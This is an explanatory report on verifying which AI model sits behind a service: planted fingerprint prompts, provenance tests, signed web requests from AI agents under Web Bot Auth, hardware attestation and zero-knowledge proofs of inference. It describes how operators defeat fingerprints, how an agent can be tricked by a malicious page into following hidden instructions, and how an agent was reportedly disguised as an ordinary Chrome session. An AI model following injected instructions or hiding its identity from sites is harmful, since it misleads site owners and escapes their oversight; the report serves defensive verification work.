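That argument is too optimistic, because a copy only has to match the original's answers to the kinds of questions auditors ask, and could still be much worse at difficult work. In the reseller study, Qwen2.5-7B came within two percentage points of GPT-4o-mini on a science benchmark, but it solved 3% of a set of competition maths problems while GPT-4o-mini solved 14%. Obscure facts are probably harder to copy than a preference for the number 42, since a small model can store fewer of them and ordinary training conversations would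 seldom mention them.

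## Secret prompts that owners plant in their models

A developer whose model has leaked may suspect that someone else's service is running a copy under another name. A buyer's audit cannot settle this, because the operator may have altered the copy and will deny its origin. The developer can train the model in advance to give a set answer to a secret prompt, and later send that prompt to the suspect service. In published tests, these planted fingerprints usually survived further training and compression, but they did much worse when researchers played an operator trying to avoid detection.

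### What the owner has to show

An employee may steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or an outside company that hosts the model may reuse it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a case without theft, in which a start-up downloads an openly released model, trains it a little further, and claims to have built it from scratch to get around the licence.

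The owner can usually only send prompts to the service and read the answers. The evidence also has to convince a third party, such as a judge, who has no reason to trust either the operator's claim to have built the model or the accuser's claim to own it.

### How a planted fingerprint works

The owner picks a prompt that ordinary users are very unlikely to type and trains the model to begin its answer with a set phrase, such as "Without a doubt". Another model would hardly ever begin its answer that way. If a suspect service does, it is probably running the owner's model or one derived from it.

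The prompt works much like a password, so the test relies on a secret rather than an ability. Unlike someone who signs with a private key, the owner has to send the secret itself to the service, where the operator can record it, so each use gives one prompt away. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *iSeal* that in a lawsuit, too, the owner must show the other side at least one prompt and its answer. The operator can then warn others and train the model to forget that answer.

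A zero-knowledge proof could keep the prompt secret in court. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes a system that produces a proof of ownership of about 128 bytes, which anyone can check in under a second. The owner would still have to reveal the prompt to a service that accepts only ordinary text.

### Chain & Hash

Suppose a developer shows a judge ten strange prompts and the answers that a rival's service gave to them. The developer may have planted those answers in its own model, or may have just typed strange prompts into the rival's service and recorded the answers.

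Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, deal with this by taking the choice of answers away from the owner. Their method, developed at Microsoft, has four steps:

1. The owner writes a complete set of prompts, for example ten, and a list of 256 possible answers.
2. For each prompt, a hash function turns the prompt, the whole set and the list into a number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation.
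3. That number selects the prompt's answer from the list.
4. The owner trains the model to give the selected answers.

A judge who has the prompts and the list can repeat the calculation. Changing one word in one prompt changes the number for every prompt, so the owner has to settle the whole set before training. Someone who invents ten prompts afterwards cannot choose the answers to suit the rival's model. The chance that all ten answers match the model's by luck is at most 1 in 256¹⁰, or about one in a trillion trillion.

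The test requires only two matches out of ten, because some planted answers may not survive. If each prompt works 90% of the time, a genuine copy will almost always pass. Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unrelated model matches one prompt in 1,000 by chance, which is higher than any rate they measured. At that rate, an unrelated model would pass about once in 22,000 tests.

That figure applies to a single set of prompts. An accuser could prepare many sets and present only the one that fits, so the two-match rule protects an honest rival much less than the odds against ten matches suggest.

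A thief can also plant prompts in a stolen copy of a model and claim to own it. Russinovich and colleagues would settle such a dispute by testing the earliest public version of the model. The real owner's prompts work on both that version and the stolen copy, while the thief's work only on the copy. This test does not help an owner whose model leaked before its release, since the earliest public version may then be the thief's.

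### Survival and side effects

The researchers planted prompts in four open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The models then gave the planted answers with an average probability of 94% to 100%, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Compressing the models to eight bits per number lowered this probability by less than 2.5%.

System prompts can do more harm, because an instruction such as to talk like a pirate may change the start of every answer. With an earlier method, the probability of the planted answer fell below 4% under most such instructions. Chain & Hash trains the model with many different system prompts. With this training, the probability stayed above 99% for secret prompts made of random strings and averaged 83% for those that look like ordinary questions.

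To measure the effect of further training, the researchers calculated how many attempts an owner would need for a 99% chance of two matches. An attempt evidently means a run through the set, since a single attempt was often enough. The ranges below cover eight settings, seven of which included a system prompt.

| Model and further training | Attempts with random strings | Attempts with ordinary-looking questions |
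|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, general instructions | 1–2 | 1–270 |
| Llama 3 8B, general instructions, then medical conversations | 2–6 | 3–35 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, medical conversations | 1–25 | 1–2 |

In tests by Russinovich and colleagues, random strings survived further training better in the basic model but worse in the version already trained to follow instructions. They nevertheless conclude that random strings survive better. Random strings are also easier for a service to recognise.

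Planting the prompts had little effect on the usefulness of the three instruction-trained models, whose scores on standard tests fell by about 3% at most. The basic Llama model changed more. With ordinary-looking questions, its score on school maths problems fell by 6%, while its score for following instructions rose by 17%, probably because the training included many different system prompts.

### When the suspect controls the service

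An operator might further train or compress a model for ordinary reasons. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) instead studies a host that wants to defeat the test. Its attacks completely bypassed ten recently proposed fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful to customers.

Xiong and colleagues found that after an operator learns one prompt and its answer, the success rate of two earlier methods falls sharply within a few rounds of retraining. In the hardest test in the Chain & Hash paper, the service altered its answers before returning them, and two of the ten prompts still matched. The researchers count this as a success, but one fewer match would have been a failure. If each prompt has a one-in-five chance of working, a set of ten will produce two or more matches only about 62% of the time.

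An owner can hold many prompts in reserve. Russinovich and colleagues cite a technique for planting thousands of them in one model. An owner with 1,000 prompts who used ten for each check could make 100 checks without repeating any. With a reserve, revealing a prompt does less harm, provided that knowing some prompts does not help the operator find the rest. A reserve does not help against a weakness in the scheme itself, which would affect the unused prompts too.

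Newer designs try to leave less for the operator to find. In iSeal, a secret program outside the model turns text into code, and the owner trains the model to turn the code back into text. A trusted registry keeps the program, and only the judge sends the test prompts. Xiong and colleagues report that iSeal identified all 12 models they tested, despite more than ten kinds of attack. They also say it does little harm to a model's abilities, but Mistral 7B's score on a set of language tasks fell from 64% to 55%.

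*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads the evidence over many ordinary-looking prompts, so an owner can still recover the signature when some answers fail. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) hides the signal in how a model organises its answers on a chosen subject, rather than in fixed prompts and answers. The paper acknowledges that an operator who saw enough checks might work out part of the pattern, and it leaves deliberate removal as an unsolved problem.

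### Tests that plant nothing

*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) notes that an owner cannot add a fingerprint to copies already in circulation. The owner can instead look for similarities between the suspect model and the original that unrelated models do not share.

Nikolić and colleagues send short random prompts to the original model and the suspect, and count how often the two continue with the same word or part of a word. They leave out prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to". They then compare the suspect with a group of unrelated control models in the same way. If the suspect agrees with the original on 40% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control model on 33%, the gap is more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They conclude that the suspect descends from the original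 only if it agrees with the original significantly more often than with any control model.

Researchers ran the test on more than 600 models, and it had to pick the parent from a list. Of its findings of descent, 90% to 95% were correct (its precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the models that were derived from another (its recall). When the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, as an owner would, precision was close to 100% and recall was similar.

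On the larger set of models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%, because the test began to pick up similarities unrelated to descent. For example, two medical models built separately may answer alike because they do the same job. The choice of control models matters even more. With only four chosen at random, precision fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on the other.

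Most of the models in the larger set were derived from another model. If few suspects are copies, a larger share of the accusations will be wrong. The search is still useful to a company that has found a fault in one model and needs a list of related models to inspect, because nobody is hiding the models' origins and a wrong entry does little harm. The tests did not include operators who try to disguise a model's origin.

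*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMPrint, a method that searches for prompts on which the original model only slightly prefers one word to another. A model derived from the original tends to keep these preferences, while an unrelated model is unlikely to share a few hundred of them. If the service returns only text, the owner has to repeat each prompt to find out which word the model prefers. Repeating 300 prompts 100 times each takes 30,000 requests.

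The researchers tested LLMPrint on 463 further-trained and 233 compressed models. Using only text from the suspect, it had these results:

| Original model | Further-trained copies detected | Compressed copies detected | Highest rate of false accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.4% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 89.3% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.8% | 81.2% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 96.1% | 88.9% | 0% |
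| SmolLM2 135M | 86.7% | 90.0% | 0% |

The false accusation rates look very low, but the unrelated models tested against each original all descended from just four other models. Hundreds of models with so few ancestors are much weaker evidence than hundreds that different companies built separately.

Hu and colleagues argue that LLMPrint mostly misses copies that further training has damaged. The Mistral copies it missed had lost about 20 percentage points on at least one standard test. For DeepSeek-R1, however, the average loss was only about six points, so some of the missed copies may still have been worth using.

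An expert can get better evidence by inspecting the weights than by using any set of prompts. In *AWM*, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared weights and correctly classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. An owner who can only send prompts would need the operator's cooperation or a court order to have the weights inspected.

### False claims of ownership

A dishonest accuser can use an ownership test to make a false claim of theft. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, produced evidence against models that nobody had stolen by using inputs that draw the same response from many unrelated models. Registering the inputs early does not prevent this, because the date does not show that they are specific to one model. *FIT-Print* (2025) explains that a dishonest developer could register such inputs first and then claim any model that someone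 else registers later.

Xiong and colleagues consider methods that plant nothing in a model to be especially exposed to false claims, because anyone with access to the model can extract a pattern from it and claim to be the owner. *SELF* (2025) gives a similar warning about tests based on a model's behaviour. The control models in LLMPrint and provenance testing measure how often unrelated models agree by coincidence, but they don't account for an accuser who chooses the prompts in bad faith. Chain & Hash limits the accuser's freedom by calculating the answers, and iSeal limits it by letting the judge choose the prompts.

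### What a match proves

A convincing match shows that the answers came from the owner's model or a descendant of it, but not which version is running. *Stemma* (2026), another test that plants nothing, counts two models as related whether they are identical or one derives from the other.

A match also doesn't show who took the model. If the owner gave each business partner a copy with different planted prompts, a match could indicate which copy leaked, but the culprit might be the partner, one of its employees or a hacker. People with several copies could also compare them to look for the prompts. Russinovich and colleagues guard against this by having every pair of versions share at least two prompts, which requires 90 prompts for ten versions.

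The service may return the planted answer without having a copy of the model, if it secretly relays its customers' prompts to the owner's official service. Relaying prompts may break the terms of use, but it is not theft of the weights.

Planted prompts are also unlikely to reveal that a rival has distilled the model, because the rival would probably never have sent them to the model. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) addresses that case by marking the text a model writes, so that models trained on it show traces of the mark.

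## Signed web requests from AI agents

Each test of a planted fingerprint reveals one of the owner's secret prompts, whereas a digital signature can be checked without revealing the private key. Under Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, an AI agent signs its requests to websites, and each site can check whose key produced the signature. Better AI models do not make these signatures easier to forge. However, signing is voluntary, so an agent posing as a person can leave the signature out.

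### One signed request

Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, recorded a request that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent sent to a test page. Every web request includes headers, which are lines of text that describe it. The user-agent header, where a program gives its own name, described an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. Three other headers identified the agent:

| Header | What it contained |
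|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | ChatGPT's web domain |
| Signature-Input | A list of the signed parts, the times of signing and expiry, and a label for the key |
| Signature | The signature itself |

The check works as follows:

1. OpenAI publishes its public key in advance at a fixed location on ChatGPT's domain.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign the address of Willison's site, the page it wants, the type of request and the name of ChatGPT's domain.
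3. The site fetches the public key from that domain and checks the signature, which fails if anyone has changed a signed part.
4. The site confirms that the signature has not expired, in this case an hour after signing, and that the signed address is its own.

The last check limits relay, since a dishonest shop cannot forward a signed request to a bank and pose as ChatGPT.

Signatures give less protection against reuse on the same site. The current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), lets an agent sign the site's address without signing the particular page. Anyone who copied such a request could use its signature for any other page on the site until it expired, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. ChatGPT's agent also signed the page and the type of request, which makes a copy much less useful. The signature doesn't protect the contents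 of a submitted form unless the agent adds a summary of them and signs that too.

In Willison's example, the agent chose the time and a random number itself, so the site issued no challenge. The draft also allows a site to refuse a request and ask for a new signature that includes a one-time number. If the site picks that number, the exchange is a challenge-response test in the strict sense.

### What signatures replace

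Any program can put any name in its user-agent header. Even legitimate agents have a reason to use a misleading name, because many run inside an ordinary browser and need sites to treat them as that browser for pages to display properly.

Sites can also compare the network address of a request with a list that the operator publishes. But many operators rent computers from cloud companies, which own the addresses, so a match is weak evidence of who sent the request. Meunier and Major add that buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and that the block may have a bad reputation from earlier use. Sharing a password with every site is impractical for an agent that might visit any of them.

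The older checks also differ from one company to the next. When crawlers from Bing and Yandex visited the same test site, Willison verified Bing's with a Microsoft tool, after solving "a particularly taxing CAPTCHA", and Yandex's by looking up the name registered for its network address. With Web Bot Auth, a site can use one procedure for every operator that signs its requests.

### The standard and its adoption in late 2026

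The underlying method, HTTP Message Signatures, has been a published standard since February 2024. On October 23, 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, approved a working group to adapt the method for bots and agents, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. The group was due to send its main specifications to the IETF's steering group by April 2026. It did not adopt the draft by Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, until September 1, and the draft had not reached the steering group by then.

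Companies have started using the protocol anyway. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the cloud browser signs its requests and that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which protect or host websites, check the signatures automatically. Genuine requests can still fail if an intermediate server removes or alters the headers, so OpenAI advises site owners to look for this first.

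Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that the company signs only some requests from Google-Agent, which browses on users' instructions. A site that rejected every unsigned request from Google-Agent would therefore turn away genuine ones. The guide says that sites should continue to check names and network addresses. Google published it in May 2026, and the company's *Changelog* lists no revision to it up to November 24.

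*Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports findings by the bot-detection company DataDome that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around October 12 without announcing it. Few of Muse's requests were signed by the end of that month. Cloudflare has described work with Amazon's AgentCore, a service on which other businesses run agents, to let each business sign its agents' requests with its own key. Sites could then block one business's agent without blocking every agent on AgentCore.

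### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

A shop that receives an order from an agent needs to know more than which company operates the agent. Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to provide some of that additional information. The protocol uses the same signature standard, and Visa describes it as a way for merchants to recognise "Visa-approved" agents.

Electronic Payments International lists three additions: what the agent intends to do, details that help the merchant recognise the customer, and payment information. The payment information is optional. Visa limited the first specifications to its own network. According to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*, Mastercard's Agent Pay also relies on Web Bot Auth to authenticate the agent.

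Suppose an agent asks to buy running shoes for a returning customer. If the signature covers those details, the shop can tell that an approved agent sent them and that nobody altered them on the way. The agent may still have misunderstood the customer, who wanted hiking boots. Visa's approval gives the shop a reason to trust the agent in general, which a signature from an unknown operator would not, but it doesn't show what the customer asked for this time.

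### What a valid signature proves

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at the stated address signed the listed parts of the request. It does not quite prove that the same party sent this copy, because someone else could reuse the signature. They add that it does not show whether the agent is harmless or has permission for what it is doing.

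The signature also does not show which model is running. OpenAI could change the model behind its browser and continue to sign with the same key. The site cannot tell whether a person is dictating every word, and aCAPTCHA's timed questions do not show this either.

An agent's behaviour can change while its key stays the same. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into following hidden instructions, the agent's next requests will still have valid signatures. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares knowing an agent's identity to knowing who is knocking, which does not settle whether to open the door. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) recommends that organisations also limit the action itself, for example with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer and a way to undo the result.

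Many people may share one signing key. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes the agent as an "intermediary", meaning that its end users can control what it does. A site may trust OpenAI but not every ChatGPT user. If it blocks the agent because one user committed fraud, it also blocks the honest users. The IETF group has ruled authenticating end users out of scope. World's AgentKit addresses part of the problem by linking an agent to a verified person, but only for people who have enrolled.

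Cloudflare has begun to offer sites another partial remedy. According to its *Changelog*, customers of one of its products can see which account a recognised AI assistant used to log in or sign up, and can act against that account alone. The feature covers only logins and sign-ups. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (November 2026) proposed a collaborative effort on the wider problem. A new coalition plans to take it to the IETF, although Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, notes that the coalition's members are unnamed.

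### Why better models do not help with forgery

Imitating an AI agent more closely does not make its signed requests easier to forge. A model that writes and browses exactly like ChatGPT is no closer to having the private key that signs ChatGPT's requests, and a signature that is wrong by a single digit fails just as a random one does. Deepfakes, by contrast, benefit from each improvement in the generator because they only have to look genuine enough to the person or software judging them.

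A much faster way to solve the underlying mathematical problem would threaten these signatures, but better imitation would not lead to one. Operators could also switch to another signature method, since the protocol does not depend on any particular one.

Better models could help an attacker steal a key, perhaps by finding a flaw in the operator's software or deceiving an employee. Sites could not then tell the thief's requests from the operator's. The operator's only remedy under the draft is to delete the public key from its domain and publish a new one. Sites keep copies of public keys to save time, so they would keep accepting the stolen key until they refreshed those copies. In the draft's sample key file, a copy stays valid for 24 hours.

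Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only protection that acts faster. Short lifetimes limit the reuse of a copied signature, but a thief who has the key can keep producing new signatures.

### Careless registration

Anyone can set up a domain, publish a key and sign requests. A valid signature from an unfamiliar domain does little more than let a site recognise the same party next time. An operator whose agent has a bad reputation can move to a new domain and start again, and the protocol is not designed to prevent this.

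Sites rely on directories that link keys to known companies. If a directory listed an impostor's domain under a bank's name, the domain's signatures would be valid, and every site that trusted the directory would mistake the impostor for the bank. World ID has the same weakness at enrolment.

Cloudflare now automatically reviews most applications to its directory, BotBase. Laxman explains in *BotBase for Operators* that software looks for duplicates and tests the applicant's signature or other proof of identity, then refers doubtful cases to staff. A signature test can establish that the applicant controls the key, but it cannot confirm what the applicant says the agent does. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* says that the company removes a service whose traffic does not match its stated purpose, but some sites may have admitted it by then.

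### Agents that do not sign

An impostor that can pass as an ordinary visitor doesn't need to forge a signature. Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major stress that a site learns nothing from a missing signature. The visitor could be a person, an old search crawler or an agent in disguise. Loosemore points out that some agents work inside the customer's own browser or app, where a site may not be able to tell them from the customer. The site then has to rely on background scoring and similar methods again.

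Operators that sign their agents' requests may also lose access to pages that less honest operators can still reach. Since September 15, 2026, Cloudflare's default settings for websites new to its service have blocked recognised agents on pages that show advertising. An agent that Cloudflare does not recognise appears as ordinary traffic, at least in the company's record of logins.

Amazon accused the AI company Perplexity of deliberately disguising its Comet shopping agent as an ordinary Chrome session. TollBit (2026) reported that a US federal judge barred Comet from Amazon in March. Amazon said it had warned Perplexity at least five times since November 2024. A court order can deter a company with a reputation and assets to protect, but it would have much less effect on an anonymous fraudster.

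### Who decides which agents to recognise

Most site owners do not have time to assess hundreds of agents, and many rely on the companies that protect their sites to do it. Cloudflare is especially influential because it delivers content for nearly 20% of the internet, according to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*. Cloudflare gives "Verified" status to agents that identify themselves honestly, keep to reasonable request rates and obey sites' published instructions to crawlers. It can withdraw that status from all of an organisation's agents after repeated violations.

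Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, supports signed requests but objects to Cloudflare's role as arbiter. At the time, operators had to apply, meet Cloudflare's policies and generate enough traffic, and Cloudflare dropped agents whose traffic went quiet. The article accepts that this is quality control for Cloudflare's customers but also calls it "gatekeeping in the broader web context". The traffic minimum is hardest on new developers, whose agents may need recognition before they can attract users. Agent Community, which published the article, has an interest in the matter because it has launched its own verification scheme.

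Cloudflare replies that the choice belongs to site owners, who can admit or block any agent. It has also proposed an open format for registries, which would list the addresses where agents' keys can be found. Anyone could write a registry or import someone else's. In August 2026 Cloudflare began telling rejected applicants why they were rejected and letting them correct their entries. This answers complaints about secrecy, but Cloudflare still decides which applicants to accept.

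The IETF has tried to avoid concentrating power. An early *DRAFT Charter* said the design should not create new "choke points" around the identity of non-browser clients. Under the approved charter, on the IETF's page for the group, members should avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and consider the effects on the web's openness. The charter also excludes tracking or assigning reputations, which leaves those judgements to others, such as Cloudflare.

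The protocol itself does not create a gatekeeper, because any operator can publish a key and any site can check it without Cloudflare. The critics have a stronger case about default settings, because an open registry makes little difference if most site owners never import one. Cloudflare also has a commercial stake in how sites treat agents. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* says that some agents use its remote browser service and others use similar products from Browserbase and Anchor Browser. The company therefore sets the rules for recognizing agents that run on its competitors' products as well as its own.

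## Attested hardware and proofs of computation for AI models

A signature on a web request stays valid even if the company that signs it swaps the model behind its agent. To prove which model produced an answer, a provider needs evidence tied to the model's weights. One option is attestation, in which a protected processor signs a statement about which software it is running. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the answer follows from particular weights without revealing them. Attestation takes much less computing, but the verifier has to trust the chip's maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. The fastest published proofs take about 40 to 95 times as much computing as producing the answer. With either method, someone still has to confirm that the weights belong to the advertised model.

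### How attestation works

A protected processor, or trusted execution environment, shields a program and its data so that even the machine's operator can't normally read or change them. It also holds a private key that the manufacturer has certified. A check on an AI model works as follows:

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number.
2. The processor measures the software it has loaded by calculating its hash, which changes if any part of the software does. That software then calculates a hash of the model weights.
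3. The processor signs both hashes together with the random number.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the hashes with published values.

This is a challenge-response test that relies on a key in hardware. The random number in the challenge stops the provider from replaying evidence recorded earlier, when the right model was loaded.

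The processor directly measures only the software, so the verifier also needs a reason to trust what that software reports about the weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a server with public code and secret weights. Anyone can read the code to see how it calculates the hash of the weights. If the code were also secret, the verifier would have to trust the provider about what the measured program does.

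The evidence also has to be tied to the answer. Otherwise a provider could keep one machine running the measured software for attestation and send customers' prompts to a cheaper model elsewhere. To prevent this, the protected software can create its own key pair, have the processor include the public key in the signed statement, and sign every answer with the private key. A customer who checks both signatures knows that the answer came from the measured software.

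### Protected machines in use

Large cloud companies already rent out such machines. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all promoting them for AI by 2024. In May 2025 Google announced protected machines with Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used to run large models. A business that rents one can check what is running on it, but its customers can do the same only if the business passes the evidence on to them.

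Attestation can also protect a model's owner. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design in which a chip measures each stage of a server's start-up. A separate key server, rather than a customer, acts as the verifier and releases keys only if the measurements match. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes the companies describing the design as "just a sketch of our research to start a conversation".

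Cai and colleagues note that protected hardware slows a model down less than zero-knowledge proofs do, because the processor signs a measurement of what it loaded and doesn't have to prove each step of the arithmetic. Its drawback, in their view, is that it depends on the provider's infrastructure. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that this kind of attestation works only on certain GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A provider that runs its models on those chips would have to move the models to supported GPUs to use it.

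SecurityWeek reported that in 2025 researchers published physical attacks that broke the protection on recent Intel and AMD processors and, with it, the attestation of Nvidia GPUs. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its products are not designed to resist such attacks. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same view and said it had no plans for a fix, and that there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack in practice. Nvidia's paper on the H100 also lists sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope.

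That position is reasonable for a company that rents machines from a large cloud provider and worries mainly about hackers. It is less reassuring when a verifier is checking whether a model provider has swapped its model, because the model provider may own the machine. Anyone who extracted an attestation key could sign false measurements that the verifier could not tell from real ones. A model provider that rents its machines lacks an owner's access to them, so a verifier needs to know who has custody of the hardware as well as what it attests.

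### Proving that an answer follows from the weights

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a value calculated from the weights that fixes them without revealing them. It then runs the model on the customer's prompt and returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The customer can check the proof on an ordinary computer without having the weights. The prompt serves as the challenge, since a proof made for one prompt is not valid for another.

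Language models usually choose each token at random from the likely candidates, which would leave a dishonest provider some freedom to pick a convenient answer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) removes that freedom by deriving the random choices from a number the customer supplies. The proof then covers every token and where the answer stops.

For years such proofs were practical only for small models or short texts. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, cite zkLLM, which took just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. Without a GPU, proofs are slow even for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured average times of 104 seconds for the small version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds for the large one, using 32 processor threads and only 16 tokens of text.

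Two much faster systems, FlashProve and Sable, appeared in November 2026. Anthropic developed FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and introduced it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Solberg of MoonMath.ai published Sable. The figures for FlashProve below come mainly from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

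| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters, all used for every token |
| Length of text | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens (up to 16,384 tested) |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second, in batches | About 44 tokens a second |
| Computing compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
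| Size of proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve averages about nine seconds for the same amount of text, but it reaches this speed by working on 24 requests at once, so a single customer would wait longer. If all the proofs in a batch finish together, they take nearly four minutes.

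Although Llama 4 Maverick is the larger model in the table, it does less work per token than Sable's model because it uses only a small part of its network for each token, and FlashProve has to prove only that part. The overheads relative to normal running are not directly comparable either, because the baselines differ and a slower baseline makes the overhead look smaller. Anthropic compared FlashProve with widely used serving software on eight H100s, while Solberg used Sable's own serving program.

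The systems also prove different things. By default, FlashProve checks only one token, confirming that it is the model's most likely continuation of the preceding text. A second setting covers every token of a stored reply but applies a looser test. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that it does not check random choices and that a provider could cut a reply short and still have a valid proof of the shorter version.

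Sable's main weakness is that its proofs reveal some information about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so the current version is meant for auditors of open models. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can be used for only a limited number of proofs. A commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests.

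FlashProve's developers wrote machine-checked Lean proofs of its main security guarantees, partly because Claude had helped build the system and Claude's choices can be hard to audit. Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same protocol, so people still have to compare them by hand.

### The provable version of a model

These proof systems work with whole numbers, while language models normally calculate with rounded decimals. The developers therefore convert the model to an integer version and prove what that version does. Solberg lists two further difficulties. The numbers must stay within the limit of the proof system's arithmetic, or a false calculation could pass, and the record of the work for one text of 16,384 tokens contains about 600 billion values.

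Converting a model to integers changes some of its answers. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time, compared with about 94% and 96% for two common forms of eight-bit compression. The integer version scored 81.8% on a broad multiple-choice exam, where the original scored 83.2%, and 88.0% on school maths problems, where the original scored 88.6%. FlashProve's integer version chose a different token from the original at 6.8% of positions in one text collection and 9.4% in another.

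A customer who demands a proof from Sable therefore gets a model that differs from the original more than some compressed copies do. Statistical audits often miss compression of that kind, but here the provider can disclose the change and let customers decide whether they mind. The loss of accuracy varies between models, and Solberg found that a free adjustment to the conversion roughly halved one model's gap in how well it predicted text.

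Song regards the integer version as a more basic problem. If a provider serves the ordinary model and tries to prove the answer with the integer one, their outputs will sometimes differ, particularly in long texts or where two tokens are almost equally likely. An honest provider then cannot give a valid proof. Solberg avoids this by requiring the provider to serve the integer version, which means replacing the software that runs the model.

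### Proving or checking only part of the work

Sable's proof of a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. That is little for a medical or legal question but a lot for a chatbot with millions of users. Gong and colleagues explain that a provider can send answers immediately and later produce proofs only for the requests an auditor selects.

If proving takes 50 times as much computing as answering, and an auditor selects one request in a hundred for proof, the provider's total computing rises by about half instead of fiftyfold. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 10% of requests, a random selection of 44 would include at least one of them 99% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴⁴). The auditor chooses after the answers have gone out, so the provider can't give the selected requests special treatment. In a statistical audit, a provider that recognises the test questions can.

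An auditor can also check part of the calculation behind a single answer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values in the calculation, then reveals the ones along a path through the network. For Llama 2 7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check about 12 milliseconds, whereas proving the same model's calculation with zkLLM took 388 seconds. The provider also has to reveal the weights along the path, so this version does not suit a developer who wants to keep all its weights secret.

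The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong and the auditor checks k pieces at random, the chance of finding an error is 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. Ten checks will almost certainly find an error if the provider got half the work wrong, but the chance is less than 10% if only 1% of the work is wrong. Raising that chance to 99% would take 459 checks.

Song's FlashProve-Next combines sampling with a zero-knowledge proof, without changing how the model runs. The provider records its calculations as it answers and later proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within normal rounding error. In tests on five models, these error tolerances rejected none of about 3.8 million honestly calculated pieces.

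At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half the work on every answer and still pass. Song argues that this is acceptable because realistic cheating affects far more than half, since switching to a cheaper model makes every piece wrong. A buyer who worries about smaller shortcuts can lower the limit to a tenth, but this raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by 6.6.

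The prototype is also slow. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size of Sable's, took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song has not finished proving that this version reveals nothing about the weights. Sampling allows some checks to run with very little compute, but so far not the ones that also keep the model secret.

### Running the model again

An auditor who has the model's weights can check answers without cryptography by running the same prompt and comparing the results. However, two runs of the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* aims to prevent this.

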